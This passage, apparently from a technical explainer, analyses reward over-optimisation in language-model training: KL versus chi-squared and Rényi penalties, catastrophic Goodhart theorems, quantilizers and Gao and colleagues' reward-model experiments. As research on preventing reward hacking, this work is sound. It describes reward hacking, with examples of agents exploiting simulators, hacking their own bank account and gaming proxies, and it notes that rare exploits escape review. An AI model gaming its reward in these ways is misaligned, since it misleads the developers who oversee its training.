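Errors above a million are a billion times rarer than errors above a thousand, but they are a thousand times larger, so a thousandth of the probability is enough to produce the same rise. The KL divergence depends on the rarity only through its logarithm, which about doubles. Because that logarithm is multiplied by a probability a thousand times smaller, the KL divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. The last column of the table gives the most that a normally distributed target could gain at the same KL divergence.

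| Errors made more likely | New probability | Rise in average error | KL divergence (nats) | Largest possible gain in a normal target (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Above 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 15 | 0.00029 | 0.024 |
| Above 1 billion | 1 in 100 million | 15 | 0.00000043 | 0.0009 |

If the new probability falls a little more slowly as the threshold $t$ rises, the average error can grow while the KL divergence still shrinks to zero. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with a probability of $t^{-0.8}$. For the error in the table, this raises the average by 24 at a threshold of a million, with a KL divergence of 0.0005 nats, and by 95 at a threshold of a billion, with a KL divergence of 0.000003 nats.

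In general, moving a probability of $c/t$ to values above $t$ raises the mean by at least about $c$ and costs roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{\Pr(X>t)}.$$

If the tail falls more slowly than every exponential, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$ and the KL divergence tends to zero as $t$ increases. With an exponential tail, where $\Pr(X>t)=e^{-t}$, the divergence tends to $c$, so each unit of error requires about one nat. With a normal tail, the divergence grows without limit.

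This can also happen with tails lighter than a power law. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with Weibull distributions, whose tails fall like $e^{-x^\theta}$ with $\theta$ below 1. Someone draws $n$ values, then keeps the highest with probability $1/\ln n$ and otherwise keeps one at random. The information that this choice carries about the values, which is also a KL divergence, stays below 1 nat however large $n$ is. For $\theta=0.5$, a value kept at random averages 2. The value kept by this rule averages about 10 when $n$ is 1,000 and 17 when $n$ is a million, and the average keeps growing with $n$.

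### Why a smaller error does not restore the guarantee

Suppose the target is standard normal and the error follows the power law in the table. The correlation between proxy and target is 0.76. Making every error a thousand times smaller raises it to 0.9999996. A policy that adds 15 to the average error by giving extreme outcomes a total probability of 0.01 must now use outcomes much further out in the tail, where the original errors exceeded a million. The KL divergence this requires rises from 0.15 nats to 0.36.

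Making the proxy a thousand times better raises the required KL divergence by only $3p\ln 1{,}000$, or about $21p$ nats, where $p$ is the probability the policy gives to the extreme outcomes. A policy can make this increase arbitrarily small by favouring rarer outcomes with larger errors. With a probability of one in 100,000, the same rise of 15 requires a KL divergence of just 0.0005 nats, even with the improved proxy. A closer proxy means that bad policies depend on rarer outcomes, but a small KL divergence is still enough to reach those policies.

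### From distributions to language models

Theorem 1 is about a distribution of numbers. Theorem 3 of Kwa and colleagues extends the result to language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assumes that each choice of token leads to exactly one longer text and that the reward depends only on the finished text, as is usual in training on human feedback. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and has a finite mean, then for any reward level and any positive KL level, some policy has an average reward above the first and a KL divergence below the second.

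The proof applies the same construction to whole texts, multiplying the probability of every text that scores above $t$ by one factor and the probability of every other text by another. Because the factor depends only on the score, the divergence between the two distributions of texts equals the divergence between the two distributions of scores, which is already small. A language model can then reproduce the new distribution of texts by giving each next token the probability it has there, given the text so far. The divergence over whole texts is the sum of the divergences at each token, so each token's share is small too.

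Corollary 1 combines this with Theorem 2. If the target is light-tailed and errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, there are policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy approaches zero and whose average proxy value goes to infinity, while their average target value approaches a level no higher than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. Unlike their theorems on thresholds, the corollary doesn't need the error to be independent of the target, because a policy with KL divergence near zero can barely raise the average of a light-tailed target.

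The assumption about the target matters. If both target and error are heavy-tailed, anything could happen, according to a reply to a reader's question under *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, the 2024 post that presented these results. The target could go to plus or minus infinity at an arbitrarily low KL divergence, because KL barely restricts the average of any heavy-tailed quantity.

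A language model with a limited text length can produce only finitely many texts, so its reward has a maximum and cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range. The post suggests that this is more likely in open-ended tasks than with present reward models. Its examples are agents that exploit a physics simulator to get values thousands of times greater than normal, and a hypothetical agent trained to maximise its expected wealth, whose best policy includes a tiny chance of hacking its own bank account.

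### Does a light-tailed error guarantee success?

Theorem 4 of Kwa and colleagues is the hopeful one. As they state it, if $V$ and $X$ are both light-tailed, $V$ is unbounded and $U$ has a continuous distribution, then

$$\lim_{\beta\to0^+}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*(\beta)}[V]=\infty.$$

Weakening the penalty would then raise the target without limit. The theorem is false without independence, which the surrounding text assumes but the formal statement omits. Let $V$ be standard normal and let $X=-2V$. Both are light-tailed, but the proxy is $U=-V$, so optimising it drives the target to minus infinity. The narrow-window error is a less obvious counterexample.

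The printed proof also has a gap. It splits the average target at the median of the proxy, and its last step assumes that half of the average target is infinite in the limit, which is the result to be proved. With independence, the factorised weights give a direct proof by the same comparison as in the proof of Theorem 6. Outcomes worth more than $c+1$ gain a factor of at least $e^{1/\beta}$ over those worth less than $c$, and as $\beta$ falls this factor outweighs their initial rarity, however great.

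This argument needs an optimal policy to exist at every $\beta$, and light tails alone don't ensure that. Let the error $X$ be exponential with standard deviation $s$. Then $\mathbb{E}[e^{X/\beta}]$ is finite only when $\beta > s$. Otherwise, raising the error always adds more reward than KL penalty, so the objective has no maximum. If the target is normal with variance 1, its average under the optimal policy is $1/\beta$, which is below $1/s$ whenever an optimal policy exists.

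Selection above a threshold had the same ceiling of $1/s$, and a closer proxy raises it in the same way. The ceiling also matters under a KL cap. With an exponential error and a correlation of 0.89, the best use of 10 nats raises the target by about 1.8 standard deviations, compared with 4.0 for a normal error with the same correlation.

The theorem therefore needs independence and tails that fall faster than every exponential. *Exponential tilting of subweibull distributions*, a mathematical paper on when tail properties survive this kind of reweighting, classes tails by whether they fall at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda x^q}$ for some positive $\lambda$. The exponential distribution has $q=1$ and the normal distribution has $q=2$. If $q$ is above 1 for both target and error, an optimal policy exists at every $\beta$. The simple division into light and heavy tails classes the exponential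 as safe, although it is only partly so.

### Would training find the bad policies?

Theorems 1 and 3 prove that bad policies exist, but not that a developer would end up with one. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They think the reward and the KL divergence will more likely both grow large, in which case the target may grow too.

The factorised weights support them, at least for independent error. Suppose the power-law error from the table can't exceed a million, so that an optimal policy exists. At $\beta=1$ that policy almost always chooses outcomes with an error close to a million, which hugely inflates the score, and its KL divergence is about 54 nats. Yet a standard normal target still gains one standard deviation, the same as training on the target itself would achieve at that $\beta$. The independence assumption is the weak point, because outcomes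 with errors near the limit are unlikely to resemble ordinary ones in other respects.

Capping KL changes the result. Developers often adjust $\beta$ during training to hold the divergence near a chosen value, and Kwa and colleagues expect that with heavy-tailed error this would leave the target about where it started. They argue from a toy model in which a policy can adjust the quality of its responses, how often it exploits the reward, and how large the error is when it does. With KL fixed, the policy can raise its score by making its exploits more extreme, but it must then exploit less often or give worse responses. Once the score is high, giving worse responses lowers it less than exploiting less often would.

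We can check this expectation for independent error. With a KL cap of 10 nats and the same error limit of a million, the optimal policy chooses outcomes with errors close to the limit about a quarter of the time. These outcomes account for nearly all of the 10 nats, and $\beta$ has to be about 23,000 to keep the policy within the cap. The target gains 0.00004 standard deviations, compared with 4.5 for a perfect proxy. If all errors are a thousand times smaller, the correlation between proxy and target is 0.9999996 and no error exceeds 1,000, but the target still gains only 0.04 standard deviations.

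Kwa and colleagues also consider a developer who maximises a bounded function of the average proxy value, such as one that levels off at 1, minus a KL penalty. Some policies have enormous average scores and almost no divergence, so they come arbitrarily close to the maximum of 1. Any nearly optimal policy must therefore have almost no divergence either, and failure doesn't depend on the details of training. With a KL coefficient of 1, a policy within 0.001 of the maximum has a divergence of at most 0.001 nats, and a normally distributed target can gain at most 0.045 standard deviations. Kwa and colleagues recommend bounding the reward of each outcome instead, because this removes the extreme values that these policies rely on.

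All of this concerns optimal or nearly optimal policies, and a practical search may not get close to them. Best-of-60,000 sampling also has a KL divergence of 10 nats. With the proxy whose correlation is 0.9999996, its chance of drawing any outcome with an error above 1 is only 6 in 100,000, so it gains about 4.3 standard deviations. The optimal policy at the same distance gains only 0.04, because it relies on outcomes that the reference policy produces less than once in $10^{18}$ attempts, which is too rare for sampling to find them in practice.

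Reinforcement learning can go further than sampling from a fixed policy, because it changes the policy as it trains. If moderately overrated outputs resemble wildly overrated ones, reinforcing the moderate ones makes the wild ones easier to find. Training has no such gradual path to extreme errors that are isolated accidents.

A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* raised a related objection to the post's original claim that the bad policies are impossible to recognise from their behaviour because they act like the reference policy almost all the time. The commenter argued that the policy could learn the extreme outcomes only if they turned up in training, and that rewards large enough to change the policy despite being so rare would be easy to spot as outliers. The post now has "difficult" in place of "impossible", and the main remaining concern is future training methods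 that optimise better and that people can't inspect as easily. That concern seems well placed. A developer who logs rewards would notice a score of a million at once, but a reviewer who reads 1,000 outputs of a policy that exploits the reward once in 100,000 outputs has a 99% chance of finding nothing odd.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for a text that would exploit a real reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, at a low KL divergence. They used a search method that alters a text token by token to raise its score, and took the chat model Llama 2 as the reference policy. The best text they found scored only about two points above the average, and the reference policy would produce it with a probability of about $e^{-1340}$. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. With normally distributed rewards, the same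 divergence could raise the average by about five standard deviations. The trick behind Theorem 1 therefore gained almost nothing with this text. However, the search aimed only for a high score, regardless of how likely the reference policy was to write the text, and it covered a tiny part of more than $10^{2000}$ possible texts.

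## Do other limits on optimisation work where KL fails?

A KL penalty lets a policy produce huge errors while incurring only a small penalty, because it uses the logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's new and original probabilities. Other limits use the ratio itself or cap it. Under these limits the variance of the error matters, so a closer proxy can provide a guarantee that it couldn't under KL.

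### Counting the ratio instead of its logarithm

The chi-squared divergence is the average probability ratio under the new policy, minus 1:

$$\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right]-1.$$

The chi-squared divergence equals the coverage coefficient $C(\pi)$ minus 1. The policy that raised the probability of errors above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in 100, at a KL divergence of 0.15 nats, made those errors ten million times more likely. KL multiplies the logarithm of that ratio, 16.1, by the new probability of 0.01. Chi-squared multiplies the ratio itself by 0.01, which gives about 100,000.

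The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ is a family that includes both:

$$D_\alpha(\pi\|\pi_0)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right].$$

The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ tends to KL as $\alpha$ falls to 1, equals $\log(1+\chi^2)$ at $\alpha=2$, and approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio as $\alpha$ grows. The table gives these measures for the three policies that each raised the average error by about 15.

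| Errors made more likely | New probability | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Rényi, order 2 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 100,000 | 11.5 |
| Above 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00029 | 100 million | 18.4 |
| Above 1 billion | 1 in 100 million | 0.00000043 | 100 billion | 25.3 |

A policy lowers its KL divergence by moving to rarer and larger errors, but each step of that move multiplies its chi-squared divergence by a thousand.

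The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows why no cleverer policy gets around this. For any quantity $Y$,

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[Y]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[Y]\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_0}(Y)\;\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_0)}.$$

The error in the table has a standard deviation of 0.87, so raising its average by 15 takes a chi-squared divergence of at least 300. The policy that does it with the least divergence needs about 660. If every error were a thousand times smaller, the lower bound of 300 would rise a millionfold, to 300 million. The same improvement barely changed the KL divergence that a bad policy needed.

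The inequality gives no bound if the variance is infinite. When the chance of an error above $x$ falls like $x^{-1.5}$, the average error is finite but its variance isn't, and a policy can again raise the average arbitrarily far with almost no chi-squared divergence. Higher Rényi orders can work for heavier tails. For a power law with exponent $k$, order $\alpha$ works if $k$ is above $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$, which is 2 at order 2 and 1.5 at order 3.

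### What correlation guarantees

Laidlaw and colleagues use the same inequality to turn a correlation into a guarantee about the target. Let $z_U$ and $z_V$ be the proxy and target, measured in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy. The combination $z_U-\rho z_V$ then has mean zero and variance

$$1+\rho^2-2\rho\cdot\rho=1-\rho^2.$$

Putting it in place of $Y$ gives $\mathbb{E}_\pi[z_U]-\rho\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[z_V]\le\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$, and rearranging gives their Theorem 5.1:

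$$\text{target gain}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_0)}\right).$$

Both gains are measured in standard deviations. The theorem requires a positive correlation, finite variances, and a policy that produces only outcomes the reference policy can also produce. The error can be heavy-tailed and can depend on the target.

Dividing by $\rho$ makes it look as if a worse correlation gives a better guarantee. In fact, for a given proxy gain and divergence, the guarantee always rises with $\rho$, because the term under the root shrinks faster than the division compensates. (The paper's own wording on this point has the direction reversed.)

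For best-of-n with no ties, $\chi^2=n^2/(2n-1)-1$, or roughly $n/2$. If proxy scores are normally distributed, the proxy gain is $m_n$, the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. The table gives the guaranteed gain in the target and, in brackets, the gain when proxy and target are jointly normal.

| Correlation | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | Guarantee runs out at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
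| 0.5 | none (0.77) | none (1.25) | none (1.62) | n = 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 (1.38) | none (2.26) | none (2.92) | n ≈ 57 |
| 0.99 | 1.26 (1.52) | 1.53 (2.48) | 0.09 (3.21) | n ≈ 1,070 |
| 0.999 | 1.45 (1.54) | 2.20 (2.51) | 2.24 (3.24) | n ≈ 16,000 |

The proxy gain grows very slowly with $n$, while the subtracted term grows like $\sqrt{n}$, so for every correlation below 1 there is an $n$ beyond which no gain is guaranteed. A closer proxy raises that limit: cutting $1-\rho^2$ to about a tenth, as in each of the last two rows, allows 15 to 20 times as many draws. Raising the correlation from 0.9 to 0.99 increased the gain by only 10% under the jointly normal model, but here it takes best-of-100 from no guaranteed gain to a guaranteed gain of one and a half standard deviations.

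A better analysis could not move these points without further assumptions, because beyond them one can construct a target that has the same correlation with the proxy but decreases under best-of-n. This target follows the proxy at ordinary scores and drops steeply at the very highest ones, which is the extremal effect. With a correlation of 0.9 and $n=100$, the target can fall by 0.6 standard deviations.

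The bound is sometimes close to what happens. In the narrow-window example, where the correlation was 0.998, the guarantee ends when selection keeps about one outcome in 4,700. The target had already peaked when selection kept one in 2,800.

The power-law error shows the contrast with KL most clearly. With a correlation of 0.9999996 and a KL cap of 10 nats, the optimal policy raised the target by only 0.04 standard deviations. With a chi-squared cap of 30,000 instead, the amount best-of-60,000 uses, the subtracted term is 0.15 and the optimal policy raises the target by at least 4.1 standard deviations. With the original errors, which are a thousand times larger, the correlation is 0.76 and the same chi-squared cap does not guarantee any gain in the target.

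The theorem gives a reason to want a high correlation, but a developer who relies on its guarantee has to know $\rho$ very precisely. For best-of-1,000, the error must account for no more than about 2% of the proxy's variance. An error of four and a half standard deviations that occurs once in a thousand outcomes is enough to reach that limit, and a sample of 100 labelled outcomes will probably miss it.

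### Where to measure the distance

Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem applies to agents that act over many steps, and its divergence compares occupancy measures, which are the distributions of states and actions that policies visit over time. Developers usually compare action distributions instead, which describe the choices that two policies make from the same state.

Small changes in an agent's behaviour can add up over many steps. Suppose that at each step an agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaving a good state for a bad one, from which it can't return. The probability that it has left after 1,000 steps is 63%. If a new policy doubles the chance per step, that probability rises to 86%, although the KL divergence at each step is only 0.0004 nats. Laidlaw and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that a penalty on action distributions can't guarantee an improvement in the target.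 The result covers KL, chi-squared and every other divergence of the same general type, however one scales the penalty.

The two distances are identical for a chatbot that writes one answer to one prompt, but they differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools in a changing environment.

The experiments used five settings, each with a proxy that correlated with the target under the reference policy:

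- In the traffic simulator, whose proxy for short commutes was average speed, a car trained without a penalty learned to block an on-ramp so that traffic on the highway could move faster.
- An insulin controller had a proxy that emphasised the cost of insulin over the patient's health.
- A pandemic planner had a proxy that left out the political cost of restrictions.
- A small gridworld had a robot that could stand in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes appeared to be watered.
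- A chatbot had a small reward model as its proxy and a much larger one as its target.

The table shows the median target value over five training runs, at the best penalty strength for each method. For occupancy measures, it shows the better of two versions, one of which ignores actions. Higher values are better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | Action KL | Action chi-squared | Occupancy KL | Occupancy chi-squared | Trained on target |
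|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −10.24 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 7.07 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as action | same as action | not run |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. Outside the gridworld, the choice between penalising actions and penalising occupancy measures mattered more than the choice between KL and chi-squared. The insulin controller did no better than its reference policy with either penalty on actions, but much better with either penalty on occupancy measures. Chi-squared did slightly better than KL in most comparisons, but KL on occupancy measures did better in the pandemic setting.

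For the chatbot, the median difference between the two divergences was smaller than the spread between KL runs. The evidence that chi-squared is more reliable is more persuasive. A separate language model compared the trained chatbots' answers with the reference model's. With chi-squared, the trained chatbot won between 52% and 54% of the time in all five runs. With KL, four runs gave similar results, but in the fifth the chatbot won only 12% of the time.

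These results use the best penalty strength, and finding it required access to the target. In the traffic simulator, reducing the coefficient on chi-squared occupancy divergence to a quarter of its best value brought the median back to −54, nearly as bad as with no penalty.

The penalty used in training was also weaker than the one in the theorem for the outcomes that chi-squared is supposed to penalise most. Occupancy measures can't be computed directly, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to estimate the probability ratios. Exponentiating its output made training unstable, so they capped the penalty on any one outcome and dropped the top and bottom 1% of estimates before averaging.

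For language models, one can calculate the ratio exactly for any given text, but sampling still misses rare texts. A policy that gives a probability of one in 100,000 to errors above a million has a chi-squared divergence of 100 million. A sample of 1,000 outputs will almost certainly miss those errors and give an estimate near zero.

### Chi-squared for preference data

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* reaches the same divergence from a different starting point. Huang and colleagues ask whether over-optimisation happens because preference data contain too little information or because the usual algorithms use that information poorly. They argue that better algorithms can avoid much of the over-optimisation without new data.

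Their method modifies Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers without building a separate reward model. When the policy is optimal under a KL penalty, an answer's score equals $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ plus a constant. DPO therefore uses $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ as the score and adjusts the policy so that the answers people preferred score higher.

Huang and colleagues add a chi-squared term to the penalty. If the penalty is KL plus half the chi-squared divergence, the optimal policy satisfies

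$$U=\beta\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}+\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right)+\text{constant}.$$

This changes one line of the DPO code and gives $\chi^2$-Preference Optimization, or χPO. Making an answer ten million times more likely requires an implied score only $16\beta$ higher in DPO, but about ten million times $\beta$ higher in χPO.

The new formula also limits how much any answer's probability can increase. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the best policy under KL alone can multiply an answer's probability by up to 22,000. With the added term, the limit is below 9. When the judge overrates bad answers, as in the earlier example, the combined penalty at $\beta=0.1$ leaves them at 0.9% of the output, compared with 96% under KL alone. They began at 0.1%, so the policy is still slightly worse than the reference.

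The paper proves a single-policy guarantee, which needs good coverage only of the policy one wants to match. So χPO is never much worse than the reference policy when the data are sufficient. The paper also shows that a simpler remedy, adding ordinary imitation of reference answers to DPO, doesn't achieve this unless the set of available policies has a convexity property that language models lack.

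This guarantee covers only statistical error, the kind that more data would remove, and assumes that preferences reflect one underlying score. Huang and colleagues prove that when people's preferences don't fit a single score, no method can have a single-policy guarantee. If the people who compare answers consistently prefer confident mistakes, χPO will learn the wrong target from their data. The correlation bound does cover such systematic errors, but a developer can use it only by measuring the proxy's correlation with what they really want.

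### Rényi limits and quantilizers

Zhang and colleagues study what happens when a developer caps the Rényi divergence at some order above 1. Unless the cap is so loose that the policy can simply produce the highest-scoring outcomes every time, the optimal policy has the form

$$\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\;\propto\;\big(U(x)-t\big)_+^{1/(\alpha-1)}.$$

The plus sign means that outcomes scoring below the threshold $t$ get no probability. Above the threshold, an outcome's weight grows like a power of its score instead of exponentially. The growth is linear at order 2 and like a square root at order 3. With $t=0$ and $\beta=1$, an outcome scoring 100 gets ten times the weight of one scoring 10 at order 2, about three times at order 3, and $e^{90}$ times under a KL penalty.

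As the order increases further, the exponent approaches zero and the weights above the threshold become equal, so the policy picks at random from the top scorers. This is a quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. Laidlaw and colleagues list it among the alternatives to their own method. It draws from the top fraction $q$ of the reference distribution, so no outcome can become more than $1/q$ times as likely. If $q$ is one in 1,000, errors above 1,000 that used to occur once in a billion outcomes can occur at most once in a million. They can then add at most 0.0015 to the average error, instead of 15.

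Quantilizing is selection above a threshold, so all the results on threshold selection apply, including the one that heavy-tailed independent error removes the whole benefit as $q$ approaches zero. The cap limits the damage at a given $q$, but someone still has to choose $q$ well, and a closer proxy allows a smaller $q$. With normally distributed proxy scores, the correlation guarantee holds down to a $q$ of 4% when the correlation is 0.9, and down to 0.2% when it is 0.99.

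Theorem 5.2 of Zhang and colleagues limits how far the proxy can rise under a Rényi cap. It assumes that the chance of a score above $x$ falls at least as fast as $e^{-(x/K)^\theta}$, up to a constant factor, for some scale $K$ and some positive $\theta$. If $\theta$ is below 1, the tail can be heavy. For any policy,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[U]\;\le\;K\left(2^{1/\theta}\big[D_\alpha(\pi\|\pi_0)+c_{\alpha,\theta}\big]^{1/\theta}+2\right),$$

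where $c_{\alpha,\theta}$ depends only on $\alpha$ and $\theta$. A KL cap gives no finite limit here when the tail is heavy. For large divergences this is much tighter than Cauchy–Schwarz, because it grows like a power of $D_\alpha$ while $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ grows exponentially in $D_2$. For small divergences it is looser. It allows a rise of at least $2K$ even for a policy identical to the reference. It also doesn't cover power laws, whose tails are heavier than the assumption permits.

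Their Theorem 5.3 applies this to best-of-n, whose Rényi divergence is at most

$$\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\frac{n^\alpha}{\alpha(n-1)+1}.$$

At order 2 this gives the chi-squared formula used above. For large $n$ the divergence is close to $\log n$, so the winner's average proxy score grows no faster than $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$. Zhang and colleagues conclude that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart for rewards of this kind.

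That conclusion holds for the proxy but can fail for the target. Suppose the error has a tail like $e^{-\sqrt{x}}$, and the target is normal and independent of it. Theorem 5.3 applies with $\theta=0.5$, so the score stays finite at every $n$, as it would have without the theorem. Yet the error is subexponential and has the heavier tail, so by Kwa and colleagues' Theorem 5 the target returns to its starting value as $n$ grows. A developer wants to know how much of the score comes from the target, and a limit on the total doesn't determine this without an assumption about the error, such as a correlation.

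### An experiment with artificially heavy tails

Zhang and colleagues also trained a small open language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, under Rényi penalties. The proxy was a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters that they had trained on human preferences. They scored the results with a stronger reward model, with 1.7 billion parameters, that was not used in training.

The proxy's scores looked light-tailed, so the researchers made them heavy-tailed by raising their absolute value to a power of 6, 8 or 10 and keeping the sign. For comparison, they also used a power of 1, which leaves the scores unchanged. With a power of 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and 3 becomes 6,561. The ranking of the answers stays the same, so best-of-n would choose the same answers, but reinforcement learning also responds to the size of the scores.

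With a KL penalty and scores raised to a power above 1, the proxy kept rising as the policy moved away from the reference, while the judge's score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi orders from 2 to 10, the judge's score generally rose and then levelled off. Adding heavy-tailed noise to the scores instead of raising them to a power produced the same pattern, as did a test in which a policy searched for weaknesses in a reward model.

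This is useful evidence that the choice of penalty can matter when the training signal has a heavy tail. It doesn't show how often real reward models have one, since the researchers created the tail themselves. The judge is also a proxy, so a policy that learned to score well on both reward models without writing better answers would look like a success.

Another problem is that the penalty coefficient stayed at 1 throughout. Raising scores to a high power makes the largest ones thousands of times larger, so a coefficient of 1 is very weak relative to them. The Rényi divergence is never smaller than KL for the same policy, so the same coefficient gives a stronger penalty. KL might have done better with a larger coefficient. Laidlaw and colleagues made a fairer comparison by tuning each method separately, and they found a smaller difference.

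### The gains that stricter limits give up

The limits in this section work by penalising rare outcomes, whether those outcomes are exploits or excellent answers. If the judge had been right that the answers the model gives 0.1% of the time were better, training with the KL penalty at $\beta=0.1$ would have produced the better answer 96% of the time, and training with the combined penalty only 0.9%. A policy that gives half its probability to an answer the reference model writes once in a million attempts has a KL divergence of 6.2 nats but a chi-squared divergence of 250,000.

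Penalties limited improvement much more in some of Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments than in others. In the traffic and insulin settings, training with the chi-squared penalty on occupancy still achieved about 85% of the improvement that training on the target did. In the pandemic setting it achieved 16%, and even with the best penalty, KL on occupancy, training achieved only 21%.

A developer who insists on the guarantee will sometimes gain nothing. For every correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a task in which some policy improves both proxy and target, yet the guaranteed gain is never above zero. The policy has a real choice in only one state, and there the proxy ranks the two actions correctly. Variation in the other states, where the policy has no choice, lowers the correlation. A partial remedy may be to measure the correlation separately within each state,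 or among answers to the same question. In the constructed task, this would have shown that the proxy was safe to follow.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, try to avoid this drawback by choosing the limit separately for each prompt. They draw a set of answers, score them, and pick one at random with weights that depend on the score. The weights can range from growing exponentially with the score, as under a KL penalty, to growing linearly, as under a chi-squared penalty. With scores between 0 and 1 and a coefficient of 0.1, an answer that scores 1 gets 148 times the weight of one that scores 0.5 under the exponential rule, but only about twice the weight under the linear rule.

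Hsu and colleagues use the linear rule when scores are "heavy-tailed" and the exponential rule when they are "light-tailed", but they define these terms differently from the theorems on KL. Their scores can't exceed 1, so they have no heavy tail in the usual sense. They assume that the chance of scoring within $u$ of the maximum is about $u^{1/\kappa}$, and call the tail heavy when $\kappa$ is large. Under this assumption, 56% of answers score above 0.9 when $\kappa=4$, but only one in 10,000 does when $\kappa=0.25$. Their heavy tail therefore means that high scores are common, whereas in the theorems on KL it means that enormous scores are rare, but not rare enough for a KL limit to work. Their advice to be cautious with heavy tails thus applies to a different situation from the one in those theorems.

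The reasoning behind the advice is still sensible. Strong selection gains little when high scores are common, and mostly separates answers by the errors in their scores. But gentle weighting wastes the search when high scores are rare, because it will hardly ever pick the best answer.

Hsu and colleagues tested the rules on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with up to 1,024 answers per question. As the number of answers grew, best-of-n and the exponential rule typically raised accuracy at first and then lowered it. The linear rule avoided the decline but stopped improving early. The adaptive method also avoided the decline and reached higher accuracy than the linear rule.

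The linear rule is weak partly because of how it is defined. The exact chi-squared solution has a threshold that rises as the penalty weakens, so strong optimisation discards all but the best answers. In the linear rule, the threshold never rises above zero. However weak the penalty, an answer's weight is at most proportional to its score, and if the average score is 0.5, no answer can become more than twice as likely. The early plateau is therefore good evidence that excessive caution gives up real gains, but weaker evidence that a well-tuned chi-squared penalty must do so.

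## What do experiments on reward models show?

To find out when optimising a reward model starts to do harm, researchers have to measure the target as well as the proxy. For a language model, the target is how good people would judge its answers to be, and collecting enough judgements to follow a whole training run is expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a larger reward model in place of the people.

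### A reward model in place of people

The stand-in, which Gao and colleagues call the "gold" reward model, had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow instructions. The researchers took pairs of answers from a policy and labelled the one the gold model scored higher as better. They made 100,000 comparisons this way, kept a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. These were the proxies, and the gold model's score was the target. The researchers then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and recorded both scores. They scaled the gold score to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before optimisation.

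The table shows the answers best-of-n selected for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using a proxy with 12 million parameters.

| n | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
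| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The right answer has the highest proxy score among ten candidates, but among a hundred the top candidate is "a tornado", which has a much higher proxy score and a much lower gold score. Results for single questions are erratic like this, and the curves are smooth only when averaged over many questions.

The gold model also scores the pothole above the sponge, so it is an imperfect guide to human judgement too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

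### The shape of the curves

Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score is well described by

$$d\,(a-b\,d)\ \text{ for best-of-}n \qquad\text{and}\qquad d\,(a-b\log d)\ \text{ for reinforcement learning},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are coefficients fitted to the data (the paper calls them α and β). In both cases the target rises and then falls. Under best-of-n it peaks at $d=a/(2b)$, where the gold score is $a^2/(4b)$, and it is back at its starting value at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning it peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and is back at its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance.

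Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had seen results only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000. Their formula for reinforcement learning can't hold very close to the start of training, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted worse.

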